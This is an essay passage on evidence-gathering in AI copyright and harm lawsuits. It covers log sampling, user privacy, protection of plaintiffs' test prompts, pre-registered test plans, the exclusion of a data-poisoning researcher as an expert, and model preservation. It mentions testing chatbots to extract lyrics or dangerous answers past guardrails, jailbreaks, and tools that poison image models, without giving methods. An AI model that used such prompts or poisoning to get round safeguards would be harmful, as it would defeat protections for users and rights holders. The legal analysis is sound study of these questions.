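4. It produces those jobs with more than twenty fields of information about each, including what Midjourney's own moderation systems concluded about the content.
5. At the same time, it hands over a list of every identifier in the bucket with its hash value, but without any prompts or pictures.
6. Responsible staff sign a certification that they followed the method, used the real identifiers from the live database and excluded nothing except under the agreed criteria.

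The studios can hash the listed identifiers themselves, sort the results and check whether they received the right 385 jobs. Midjourney therefore can't swap an awkward job for a harmless one without falsifying the list as well. The studios also learn how many jobs are in the bucket, which they need to turn a percentage into a count.

They can also check the list for jobs they already know about. Suppose a studio's lawyers had noted 30 public pictures whose prompts named a character, and Midjourney's list omitted a random tenth of the matching jobs. There is a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 would be missing. This check is much weaker for stealth jobs, because outsiders rarely know a particular one exists.

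The list can't show whether the keywords missed relevant jobs. Someone who asks for "a cartoon Great Dane with a blue collar" may get Scooby-Doo without naming him, and unless the keywords cover that description, the job will be missing from the bucket, the list and the sample. The studios could look for such jobs by sampling those that matched no keywords, but the pictures they wanted would be rare there, so a sample of 385 would be far too small.

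Hashing the identifiers also can't prove that a stored prompt or picture is unaltered, or that the database still held every job when the search began. The studios depend on the certification and any other evidence they have for these points. The order for public jobs helps them somewhat, because Midjourney must first report metadata for the entire public population within 30 days, and the studios may then make reasonable requests for specific jobs that the sample missed.

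In return, both sides gave up the right to argue that the sample is unrepresentative. They can still dispute whether any picture infringes. This is a good deal for the studios only if the keywords are thorough, so they needed to test the keywords before agreeing.

Minerva26 contrasts this with the OpenAI cases, where it says the publishers had no information about how the 20 million conversations were chosen. That can't be right if, as OpenAI told the court, the publishers chose them from the metadata list. In that case, they knew which conversations they had requested and could check for replacements by comparing their list with what they received. A list of the whole population is useful to the side seeking the evidence even when that side draws the sample.

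### The people in the logs

OpenAI's main objection to producing all 20 million conversations was the privacy of users who had no say in the case. Removing names, contact details and identifying numbers leaves the rest of a conversation intact, including what someone wrote about their finances, immigration status or health. De-identified records can also reveal a person's identity. In 2006 America Online published the searches of 650,000 anonymised users, and two *New York Times* reporters identified one of them.

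OpenAI pointed out that the *Times* had successfully resisted producing logs from its in-house AI tool, partly by claiming reporter's privilege. Journalists' sources need special protection, but OpenAI reasonably asked why users' medical questions deserved less protection.

OpenAI proposed an alternative that it considered less intrusive. It would search the sample for strings of words from the publishers' articles and hand over the matching conversations. For the rest, it would provide only statistics from classifiers, which are programs that sort conversations by subject. The publishers' estimates implied that 1 to 6 in every 100,000 conversations concerned their work. At that rate, OpenAI would have produced 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million conversations.

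The judges accepted that users' privacy interests were genuine but found them adequately protected. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards they relied on: the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order. An appeals court had stopped the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped calls in an earlier case, but Stein reasoned that ChatGPT's users had a weaker privacy interest because they had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. He added that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome discovery possible.

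Users disclosed their conversations voluntarily, which explains why the wiretap case did not settle the matter. But confiding in ChatGPT or accepting its privacy policy is not the same as agreeing to let a newspaper's lawyers read those conversations. The protective order is a better answer to the privacy objection, because only people bound by a court order may see the ChatGPT conversations, whereas anyone could examine America Online's data.

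The argument from relevance is even stronger. OpenAI intended to argue that people overwhelmingly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to the publishers' articles, and its opponents could hardly test that claim with only the conversations OpenAI's search had picked out. They might also want to find paraphrases that a search for exact words would miss.

But the outcome also gives OpenAI's proposal some support. OpenAI now relies on a rate of 24 in 20 million, and a computer could have found those 24 without anyone reading the rest. As a compromise, the publishers' experts could have run any searches they liked over the whole sample on a neutral party's machine, and taken away only the results they could show were relevant. They could then have checked OpenAI's count and looked for paraphrases without receiving most of the conversations.

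De-identification also proved harder than either side's arguments implied. OpenAI first produced the sample on 15 December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, or nearly a thousand per conversation. Wang called this version "unusable". OpenAI produced another with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the end of fact discovery. The News Plaintiffs said it still hid some of their names and web domains, which made searching harder. News articles are full of names, so a tool that removes names to protect users can also break up the copied passages that the publishers are looking for.

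Wang left the privacy arrangements for the further 88 million conversations to the parties, who were to discuss them at a confidential settlement conference (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*). The publishers say OpenAI told them in May 2026 that the set of 78 million had been available to them on a training-data inspection machine since April 2025. If so, the publishers could have accessed the conversations for most of a year while OpenAI was opposing their release on privacy grounds. Keeping an accurate record of what is on an inspection machine would protect users better than further argument about redaction.

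In Concord the judge let Anthropic mark all the prompts and outputs "Confidential", because redacting them one by one would be impractical. Law360 reports that in August 2025 the publishers failed to get the names of people who had used Claude to obtain lyrics, because the judge was not persuaded that the case required them. Sharing the prompts and outputs but withholding the names is sensible, since the publishers could measure how often Claude produced lyrics without knowing who had asked for them.

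The rarer the conduct, the more of users' private material a sample exposes for each relevant output. If half the jobs in a Midjourney bucket show the character, the studios see about two jobs for each one they want. At the expected rate in Concord, the publishers receive nearly 17,000 pairs for each relevant one, and the publishers in the OpenAI cases received more than 800,000 conversations for each verbatim copy. Searching first reduces this exposure considerably, but only for conduct that the two sides can describe in keywords. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal user may do so in ordinary, affectionate language that no list of keywords will reliably find.

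## Challengers' own tests and their experts

A challenger who can't find a behaviour in the logs can try to produce it by testing the product. Many do this before they sue, when they have no logs and need examples for the complaint. Suppose a complaint quotes ten answers in which a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. The vendor asks whether it took 12 or 12,000 attempts to get them.

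Ten dangerous answers to 12 questions is a rate of 83%, which suggests that almost anyone who asks a similar question is in danger. Ten in 12,000 is one in 1,200. At that rate the product would still give about 830 dangerous answers per million questions, but it would be far safer than the complaint implies.

The total can also be misleading. Perhaps the lawyers got safe answers in 11,900 attempts, then found a wording that produced a dangerous dose in ten of the next 100. The overall rate is still one in 1,200, but for patients who use that wording it is one in ten. Interpreting the number of attempts therefore requires knowing what the lawyers typed and whether a patient would type it.

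A legal claim can also depend on what ordinary users do. In March 2025, a judge found that the music publishers suing Anthropic had not properly alleged that it was responsible for its users' copying, because they said only that users "might" ask Claude for lyrics. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) adds that at least some of the publishers' examples seemed to come from the publishers or their investigators.

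Lawyers have good reasons not to reveal the prompts that failed to expose a fault. Those prompts show which faults the lawyers looked for and which theories they gave up. The vendor could read the harmless answers to a jury, or use the prompts to adjust the product before an expert tests it.

American law usually treats such records as work product. An opponent can get fact work product, such as an investigator's photographs, by showing a substantial need for it. Courts repeatedly describe opinion work product, which contains a lawyer's impressions and theories, as "virtually undiscoverable". Much of the argument over failed prompts has been about whether they are fact or opinion work product.

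### Tremblay: bare facts or a lawyer's thinking

The writers who sued in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* attached to their complaint ChatGPT's summaries of their books and the prompts they had used to get them. OpenAI asked for all their other prompts and outputs, including those that didn't support their claims, according to Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026).

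On 24 June 2024, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered the plaintiffs, who were authors, to produce their unsuccessful test results, details of the accounts they had used and documents about their testing process. He considered the unsuccessful results closer to "bare facts" than to opinions, and held that the plaintiffs had given up protection for all their tests by relying on some. The defence lawyers Maatman, Donoho and Spurlock (2024), in *California Federal Court Rejects AI Class Action Plaintiffs’ Cherry Picking*, read this as a general rule that plaintiffs who quote their best results can't withhold the rest.

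District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reversed the order on 8 August, which made their reading out of date within six weeks. According to eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted*, the judge reasoned that lawyers had crafted the prompts, which therefore contained their "mental impressions and opinions about how to interrogate ChatGPT". To obtain this opinion work product, OpenAI had to show that those impressions were themselves at issue and that it had a compelling need for them, and it had shown neither.

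After the reversal, a court could still reach a different result if someone other than a lawyer ran the tests, or if the challenger used them for more than examples. Both were true in the publishers' case against Anthropic.

### Concord: the numerator and the denominator

The publishers relied on nearly 5,000 prompts and outputs from their own tests of Claude. Anthropic asked for the rest, along with the settings, arguing that the successes might have taken "hundreds of unsuccessful attempts". Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused the request on 23 May 2025, in the same order that set the size of the 5-million-record sample. She agreed with *Tremblay* that the failed prompts were work product, but found it harder to decide how much of that protection the publishers had waived.

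Waiver here is based on fairness. A party can't use some of its protected material to support its case and then withhold the rest. Someone who shows a judge only the tests that worked gains an advantage, because the opponent can't say how typical they are. The court then orders disclosure of only as much of the remaining material as it takes to remove that advantage. In May the publishers had cited their prompts only as examples, and it was unclear how they would prove that Claude gave out lyrics easily. Van Keulen therefore thought a demand for everything went too far, but she left Anthropic free to make narrower requests later.

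The publishers' plan, clearer by October, was to show that their investigators had got lyrics out of Claude even after Anthropic added guardrails to prevent it. According to Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court’s October 12, 2025 Order* (2025), Van Keulen found a "limited and narrow waiver" and ordered the publishers to disclose numbers but not prompts. This let Anthropic find out how often the guardrails had worked, since the publishers planned to argue that they had failed.

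Some of the "users" in the random sample of Claude's conversations might have been the publishers' own investigators. Only about 300 of the 5 million pairs were likely to be relevant, so even 30 from investigators would make up a tenth of them and exaggerate what ordinary users were getting. Anthropic wanted the investigators' usernames to separate the two groups. Van Keulen instead told the publishers to state how many pairs in the sample were theirs, how many had produced lyrics and how many had not.

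The two sides then argued about roughly 15,000 more pairs, which Anthropic had found by searching for the publishers' songs. The publishers objected that the set was not random and that figures from it could mislead. They were right that it could not be used to estimate a general rate, but that did not justify hiding what share of the set came from their own testing. In November van Keulen ordered the same counts for this set. *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reports that she also barred Anthropic from asking about these numbers in depositions, which are sworn interviews before trial.

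The publishers then said that their investigator and some client witnesses would testify that they had obtained lyrics with prompts "anyone could do". On 18 December 2025 van Keulen decided that Anthropic could not cross-examine these witnesses properly without seeing their failed attempts, because it needed to know how the successful prompts differed from the others, whether anyone had used a jailbreak, and whether ordinary users would type such prompts. She ordered the publishers to produce every prompt and output from the tests these witnesses ran after the suit began.

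She refused the same request for tests done before the suit. The publishers would use those tests mainly to show that lyrics were easy to get and that any infringement was wilful, and she thought counts of the results were enough to challenge this. *Anthropic’s Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part*, in eDiscovery Today, quotes her as saying that publishers "supplying the numerator" had entitled Anthropic to "discover the denominator". The counts had to separate clear successes, disputed ones such as invented lyrics, refusals triggered by the guardrails, and other harmless answers. Without these categories, a publisher and a vendor could report very different success rates from the same records.

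The order in *Concord* left lawyers' own prompts protected. But it required disclosure of prompts that lawyers had drafted and then given to an investigator or client witness to use, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025). Arnold & Porter's *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026) advises that protection depends heavily on who wrote a prompt, but in *Concord* it depended more on who ran the prompt and would testify about it.

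Lawyers generally can't both argue a case and testify in it, so although the tests they run themselves are the easiest to keep private, they are the hardest to present at trial. Cox (2026), in *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking*, calls AI testing a potential "discovery trap" for this reason.

### Disney: the prompts that the studios didn't use

Disney and the other studios suing Midjourney agreed to produce the prompts behind the pictures in their complaints, along with the other pictures Midjourney generated alongside them. Midjourney also wanted the prompts and pictures that the studios had made for the complaints but left out. On 15 June 2026 Magistrate Judge Joel Richlin refused to order the studios to produce these, treating them as "core" work product because they would reveal the studios' lawyers' theories and conclusions.

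Midjourney argued that the studios could pass off engineered pictures as typical of what its subscribers made. The judge answered that the unused prompts were "infinitesimal" in number compared with the tens of millions of subscriber prompts associated with the studios' characters, which the two sides were arranging to sample. The judge's answer is good on the question of how many infringing pictures subscribers made, which the sample can measure directly, but weaker on how hard Midjourney's safeguards are to defeat.

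The copyright scholar Tushnet (2026) makes a similar criticism in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*. She suggests that a defendant could first offer evidence that it tried to prevent infringing outputs. The plaintiff would then have to show that the safeguards didn't work, which it might be able to do without disclosing its lawyers' tests. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Richlin mostly denies Midjourney’s motion to compel discovery* (2026), it is unclear whether Disney disclosed even the number of attempts. That number would have revealed almost nothing about the lawyers' strategy.

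Midjourney also argued that the studios had already disclosed the prompts by typing them into its product, whose terms make prompts public by default. Arnold & Porter describe a February 2026 Michigan ruling that using an AI tool is not disclosure to an adversary, but the studios had used their adversary's own tool. Richlin held that waiver requires "an act inconsistent with the adversary system" and that investigating a claim before suing is not such an act.

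According to Tushnet, however, the ruling left Midjourney free to search its own records for prompts from the studios and their lawyers. A challenger who tests a hosted product leaves a record on the vendor's servers, and the secrecy of the tests may depend on whether the vendor can recognise the challenger's accounts. The requests for account details in *Tremblay* and usernames in *Concord* are therefore more important than they look. Testing a downloaded open-weight model leaves the vendor no such record.

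Midjourney asked the district judge to review the ruling. According to Mealey's *Midjourney Urges 2nd Look At Movie Industry AI Use Discovery Ruling* (2026), the company challenged the ruling's limits on evidence about the studios' own AI use, not its protection of the prompts.

### What failed tests would reveal

Some prompts reveal a lawyer's thinking. A series of 400 prompts in which the tester asks about doses, then about drug interactions, and then pretends to be a nurse would show a vendor how the lawyers think its filter works and what they may allege next. That is a reason to withhold the wording and order of the prompts, but not the number of attempts.

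It is also a poor reason to withhold repeated answers to a question that the complaint already quotes. If lawyers asked one question 50 times and published the worst answer, the vendor already knows the question. The other 49 answers are facts about the chatbot, much like the failed results that Illman calls "bare facts".

Scientific norms require researchers to report failed trials because anyone who runs enough trials will eventually get a striking result. A drug company that reported only the patients who recovered would tell doctors little about the drug. People who use Longpre and Appel's standard flaw report follow the same norm when they state how often a bad output appears.

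Some claims in a complaint don't require knowing how often the test attempts failed, though. One authentic answer proves that the chatbot can recommend a dangerous dose. But claims that "anyone could do" it, or that the safeguards don't work, are about frequency. A witness who makes these claims but hides the failed attempts is asking the court to estimate a rate from the successful ones alone.

Van Keulen's orders roughly follow this distinction. She required more disclosure as the publishers moved from giving examples to attacking the guardrails. Her decision on the tests from before the suit is harder to defend, because "ease of use" is also a claim about ordinary people, and counts can't show whether ordinary people would use the prompts that succeeded.

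### A test plan fixed in advance

A challenger could keep its lawyers' early experiments private and present separate tests run by an expert who will testify. Before starting, the expert would write down the prompts, the model version and settings, the number of repetitions and the rule for classifying each answer. The expert would then carry out the whole plan and report every result.

For the medicine, the expert might put 200 real patient questions to the chatbot 20 times each. Ten dangerous answers out of 4,000 would be a rate of 0.25%. If the answers were independent, the true rate would probably be between about 0.1% and 0.5%. But if all ten came from the same question, that range would be wrong, and the more important finding would be that one ordinary question gets a dangerous answer half the time. The expert should therefore report results for each question as well as the total.

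This arrangement suits American rules, under which each side can examine the methods of the other's testifying experts. On 18 May 2026, in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a federal magistrate judge in Connecticut applied those rules to an expert who had used AI to narrow down a set of documents, holding that the prompts were part of the expert's method. Prompts used to test the product at the centre of a lawsuit seem even more clearly part of an expert's method. The ruling may not last. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert’s AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) reports that the district court suspended it while considering an objection.

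A fixed test plan doesn't prevent selective reporting if lawyers choose the questions. They could test a thousand questions privately and give the expert the 20 that worked best. Even if the expert reported every result, the results would be cherry-picked. Drawing the questions at random from the vendor's logs would solve this. Where no logs are available, each side could supply half the questions.

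The vendor might also want to see the plan before the tests, which would let it correct the system's answers to those particular questions. The expert could instead give the vendor a hash of the plan before the tests and the full plan afterwards. The vendor could then confirm that nobody had changed the plan after seeing the results. A plan like this works best for short questions. It would be much harder to design one for a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user over months of conversation, because the expert would have to simulate the user.

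### Why a court barred Ben Zhao

Anyone can test a public product, but an expert needs clearance under the protective order to see source code or training data. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, artists suing four companies over AI image generators chose Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, as their expert. His team makes Glaze, which subtly changes digital artwork so that AI models can't accurately copy the artist's style. It also makes Nightshade, which alters images so that a model trained on enough of them makes mistakes, such as drawing a leather purse when asked for a cow.

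The companies objected to disclosing their secrets to Dr. Zhao because he builds tools to disrupt their models. The artists argued that Zhao was an academic who lived on grants and did not compete for the companies' customers. On 14 July 2025, Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sided with the companies in *Order Granting Defendants’ Request Regarding Disclosure to Dr. Zhao* (2025). She found that Zhao was "in functional competition" with them because his tools make models like theirs less reliable.

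Cisneros accepted that Glaze and Nightshade were essentially finished and that the companies' training data would not help Zhao develop them. But he had not agreed to stop making other such tools during the case, which she called "a wholly legitimate choice". She was concerned that he couldn't keep what he learned separate from his later research, however hard he tried, though she didn't suggest he would misuse the material deliberately. She then asked whether he had "unique knowledge" that would justify the risk, and decided that he was qualified but that other experts were too.

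District Judge William Orrick upheld the order in August. He acknowledged that none of the earlier cases had addressed this situation and that the ruling "expands" the idea of a competitor (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Relief from Pretrial Order of Magistrate Judge*, 2025). Zhao could still testify, but without seeing the most confidential material.

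The companies had strong evidence of the risk. Stability AI's *Defendants’ Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion for Relief from Nondispositive Pretrial Order* (2025) cites a new paper on Hemlock, a data-poisoning tool, in which Zhao and his co-authors complained that they could not get concrete information about the training data or image captions behind SDXL, one of Stability AI's models. Because the artists wanted Zhao to inspect that model's training data, their claim that the confidential material would bring his research "zero substantive benefit" is hard to believe.

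The requirement that Zhao's knowledge be unique is less convincing. The protective order required the companies to prove that the risk outweighed the artists' need for Zhao. But once Cisneros had found a risk, the artists in effect had to prove that no other expert could replace him, which is almost impossible in a field that has other experts.

In a letter to the court, the Plaintiffs in Andersen v. Stability AI (2025) argued that technology companies had hired many of the leading researchers, leaving few independent experts of Zhao's standing. They added that he had served as an expert in suits against Anthropic and OpenAI "without issue". Stability AI (2025) replied that those suits did not concern image models, and that a search for "text-to-image" found about 19,700 scholarly papers since 2022. That number is poor evidence of how many experts are available, because many of the papers'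 authors may work for AI companies or not want to testify against them. But the plaintiffs did not say they had looked for anyone else.

Cisneros accepted that the pool of experts was small. She gave the example of Emily Wenger of Duke University, Zhao's former student. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Cisneros asks parties in Andersen v. Stability* (2025) notes that Wenger had won recognition for her own work on Glaze. Wenger became an expert in a similar suit against Google over the defendants' objections. Her example shows that Zhao was not the only expert, but it also supports the artists' point that there are few.

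The people who best understand how a model fails are often those who attack models for a living. If judges read *Andersen* broadly, they could exclude anyone who publishes jailbreaks from serving as an expert. A narrower reading is better, because Zhao releases tools meant to make models work worse, whereas a researcher who reports a jailbreak to the vendor helps the vendor fix the flaw. Neither order binds other judges, but researchers who might want to testify now have to consider the risk of exclusion before they release an attack tool. A vendor's safe harbour would not protect them from that risk.

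A temporary pause in Zhao's work on such tools might have satisfied the court, but according to Stability AI, he and the artists would not agree to one. The artists argued that restricting his research would violate his right to free speech. Stability AI replied that anyone who sees highly confidential material in the case already has to accept a two-year ban on certain patent work. That ban may barely affect a professor, though, while a pause could halt a whole laboratory's main research for as long as the lawsuit lasts.

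The artists could also have Zhao design the tests and an expert with clearance run them on the confidential material, passing back only results that reveal no secrets. They had already proposed a data analyst, Ayyub Ibrahim, to examine the code and training data. The main drawback is the cost of a second expert.

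## Preserving the system, and what follows if evidence is lost or withheld

Even an expert allowed to see everything can examine only what the vendor has kept. Suppose a chatbot told a patient in March to take ten times the correct dose of a medicine, and the patient sues in November. By then the vendor may have replaced the model, rewritten its instructions and deleted the conversation, all in the ordinary course of business.

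### What to keep

The log matters most, because without it the two sides may not even agree on what the chatbot wrote. To find out why it gave that answer, an expert would also need:

- the weights of the model that answered, and the routing record showing which model that was
- the system instructions, and anything the product had stored about the patient from earlier chats
- the sampling settings, which control how much chance affects the answer
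- the filters in use that day, one of which might have removed a warning
- any web pages or other documents the chatbot retrieved before it answered.

Retrieved documents are easy to lose because another company often holds them. According to OpenAI's account, as summarised by the marketing trade publication PPC Land, ChatGPT turns a user's question into a query for Microsoft's search engine, Bing, receives links and short extracts, and selects which pages to open. OpenAI says that more than 96% of the infringing copies that news publishers attribute to browsing involved only Bing's extracts. The text the model read in those cases therefore came from an index that Microsoft built and keeps updating. In one exchange in OpenAI's filing, a user asked on 26 September 2024 when Hurricane Helene would reach land. If someone asked the same model that question today, its answer would be based on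 reports of the landfall instead of forecasts.

Records are also of limited use if nobody can interpret them. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI told the publishers in March 2025 that it had no documentation explaining every field in its conversation logs.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A chatbot chooses each fragment of its answer partly by chance, using probabilities that software calculates from the model's scores. The usual formula is:

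pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of fragment i, and T is the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely fragments more or less probable. Suppose that when the model is about to write a dose at a temperature of 1, the correct "5 mg" has a probability of 90% and the dangerous "50 mg" has 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the dangerous dose falls to about 1.2%. At a temperature of 2, it rises to 25%. An expert who tests the right weights at 0.5 when the deployed system ran at 1 could therefore underestimate the probability of the dangerous dose by a factor of eight.

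At a temperature of zero the software always takes the most likely fragment, but the same prompt can still produce different answers. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many other requests the machine is handling. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, measured the effect by giving an open-weight model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 fragments, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that other requests could not affect them, all 1,000 responses were identical.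 An answer can therefore be reproduced exactly, but only if the vendor was already running its product that way when the harmful answer appeared.

Most products will probably never reproduce the exact text of a logged answer. If an answer has 300 fragments and each had a probability of 90%, the chance of getting the same text again is 0.9³⁰⁰, or about 2 in 100 trillion. If a vendor repeats the question a hundred times without getting the same text, that is no evidence about whether the log is genuine.

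Reproducing a past output therefore means matching how often the system gave each kind of answer. An expert could take 1,000 logged questions about doses from the same week and put them to the restored system. If the logs contain 30 dangerous answers and the restored system gives two, the restoration is faulty, perhaps because an old instruction is missing or a newer filter is still switched on. The vendor can also run the disputed answer through the old model and record the probability of each fragment of text. A near-zero probability for any fragment suggests that the weights or settings are wrong. If the restored system passes both checks, repeated runs can show roughly how likely the dangerous dose was.

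### When a vendor retires the model

Cen and colleagues point out that updating or retiring a model can prevent anyone from examining the version that caused the harm. The challenger then can't measure how often that version gave harmful answers, find out whether a simple safeguard would have stopped them, or tell whether the fault lay in the weights or the instructions. The vendor also can't show that the harmful answer was a rare accident.

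Jane Doe, whose former boyfriend allegedly used ChatGPT to write fake psychological reports about her, blames the design of GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew that model from ChatGPT in February 2026, two months before she sued, although developers could still use it at the time. A company can restore a withdrawn model unless every copy of its weights has been deleted.

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the value that users and researchers place on older models and the possibility that the models have interests of their own, but not preserving evidence. The promise gives outsiders no right to test an old model and doesn't cover filters, routing or settings, though Anthropic publishes the main system instructions for its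 Claude apps. OpenAI gives developers dated versions of its models and announces when customers will lose access to them, but these announcements don't cover what will happen to the weights.

Cost is a poor reason to delete a model's weights. A drive big enough for a 100-billion-parameter model costs less than most lawyers charge for an hour, although a leading model is larger and needs secure storage. Keeping an old model available to customers is expensive because it occupies specialised computers, but a court that wants to preserve evidence needs only the stored copy and the software to run it. Keeping logs is harder to justify because they contain many other people's private conversations.

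### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The *New York Times* wrote to OpenAI on 23 January 2024, less than a month after suing it, to remind the company to keep its models' outputs. A year later the news publishers asked the court to make OpenAI preserve the logs that contained their content. OpenAI replied that it had no existing way to identify those conversations. This made a broad order more likely, because a judge who can't order a company to keep only the relevant chats has to order it to keep all of them or risk losing the evidence.

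On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, and to store them separately. The order covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws might require it to erase, according to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. A few days later Wang refused to reconsider because she thought it was too early to weigh the burden of keeping the logs against the need for them.

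OpenAI objected that the order overrode the choices of users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, a complaint it repeats in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. People had deleted chats or used temporary chat because OpenAI had told them the conversations would disappear. The Regulatory Review's *The Procedural Frontier of AI Litigation* describes two competing views of the judge's role. One is that the court went too far by making a private company keep such data, and the other is that it stepped in because legislators and regulators had not.

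District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the preservation order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The inference is reasonable but doesn't justify much by itself, since people also delete chats about their health, marriages and bosses.

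A better justification is that people who use ChatGPT to get around paywalls may delete more of their chats than other users do, so the surviving logs would understate the copying. But keeping a random sample of the chats awaiting deletion would have been enough to measure this bias, and would have intruded far less on users' privacy. OpenAI holds recent logs in searchable tables for 30 days before it deletes or compresses them, and Wang ordered a sampling exercise that used those tables. The results are redacted in the publishers' public filing.

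The duty to keep new chats lasted about four and a half months. On 9 October 2025 Wang approved the parties' agreement to end it as of 26 September. According to Maatman and colleagues, OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving data from certain listed accounts. A similar agreement in May would have spared many users from having their chats retained, but the publishers had little reason to offer one before they knew what OpenAI was deleting.

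### American remedies for lost evidence

An adverse inference is a court's permission to assume that missing evidence would have hurt the party responsible for its absence. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets US federal courts allow this for lost electronic evidence only in narrow circumstances. The party must have had a duty to keep the evidence because a lawsuit was under way or foreseeable, and must have lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it. The evidence must also be impossible to restore or replace. Other parts of Rule 37 deal with disobedience and concealment.

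| Basis | What the court must find | What the court can do |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 37(e)(1): lost electronic evidence | The loss harmed the other side's case | Only what is needed to cure the harm, such as barring use of the evidence that remains |
| Rule 37(e)(2): deliberate loss | The party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence | Draw an adverse inference, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the case |
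| Rule 37(b): breach of a discovery order | The party disobeyed the order | Treat facts as proved, exclude evidence, award costs or, in serious cases, decide the case |
| Rule 37(c): failure to disclose or correct information | The failure was neither justified nor harmless | Exclude the information, award costs or impose most of the penalties in 37(b) |
| The court's inherent power | The party generally acted in bad faith | Choose a penalty suited to the misconduct |

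Even gross carelessness cannot justify an adverse inference under Rule 37(e). The challenger has to prove intent, though in New York's federal courts it only has to show that intent was more likely than not. If a vendor deletes logs in breach of a court order, however, Rule 37(b) lets the judge treat facts as proved without finding that the vendor meant to destroy evidence.

A vendor breaks no duty under these rules if it deletes a model on schedule, before anyone has complained or a lawsuit is foreseeable. It would face serious consequences if it deleted the same weights after receiving a letter from the patient's lawyer. An early letter naming the product, the date and the conversation is therefore valuable, and costs almost nothing.

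Evidence of intent is often in the vendor's internal messages, including those with its lawyers. Authors suing OpenAI want to know why it deleted a set of pirated books it had allegedly used for training. Law360 reports that in November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over its in-house lawyers' communications about the deletion, and that in December the authors were asking the district judge to leave the order in place.

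### The July 2026 sanctions motion

On 9 July 2026 the news publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI under most of these rules. They allege that after the *Times* sued, OpenAI compressed tens of billions of consumer conversations, which made them unsearchable. They also allege that it destroyed nearly all the logs from its developer interface and billions of chats that users had deleted or chosen not to save. The compression is the least serious allegation, because OpenAI later retrieved the 20 million conversations for the court-ordered sample from compressed storage.

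The publishers say deletions continued after the order of 13 May 2025 and removed more than a million of the conversations they had chosen for that sample. According to their motion, OpenAI's witness, Vincent Monaco, testified that the company had considered how to comply but took no steps because compliance would be hard. His words are redacted in the public version. Any deletions after 26 September would fall outside the duty to keep new chats, though OpenAI would still have had a general duty to preserve relevant evidence.

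The other main allegation concerns Project Giraffe, which OpenAI describes as an internal effort to limit what its models reproduce, according to newspaper coverage that Currier reposted on an ethics blog. The publishers say that by June 2023, six months before the *Times* sued, the project had assembled 78 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and that OpenAI had tools to search them. Yet in May 2025 Monaco declared that OpenAI's infrastructure had no way to search a large set of output logs for specific content.

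Wang's findings so far are much narrower. She found that Monaco had not been properly prepared for his first deposition, in January 2026, though she could not tell whether he had prepared too little, prepared badly or misunderstood his role. She also found that the pattern of objections and his resulting answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning, and she ordered another three and a half hours of testimony. At a hearing in February, she said there was an "ongoing issue about how and whether" OpenAI had complied with her preservation order, but she did not find that it had disobeyed.

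OpenAI denies wrongdoing. It accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It also argued that their request relied on routine discovery practices and a mischaracterisation of events, as Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports. OpenAI also accuses the *Times* of secretly deleting evidence of the newspaper's internal use of OpenAI's models.

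OpenAI has a plausible answer on the search tools. The 78 million conversations were less than 1% of its logs, and a tool that searches a prepared collection may not work on tens of billions of compressed records. But Monaco's statement could be true of the whole archive and still leave out something the judge needed to know when deciding how large a sample OpenAI could reasonably produce. OpenAI was citing the cost of retrieving each record and removing personal details, so a ready-made collection nearly four times the size of the eventual sample was relevant, even if it would not have been representative.

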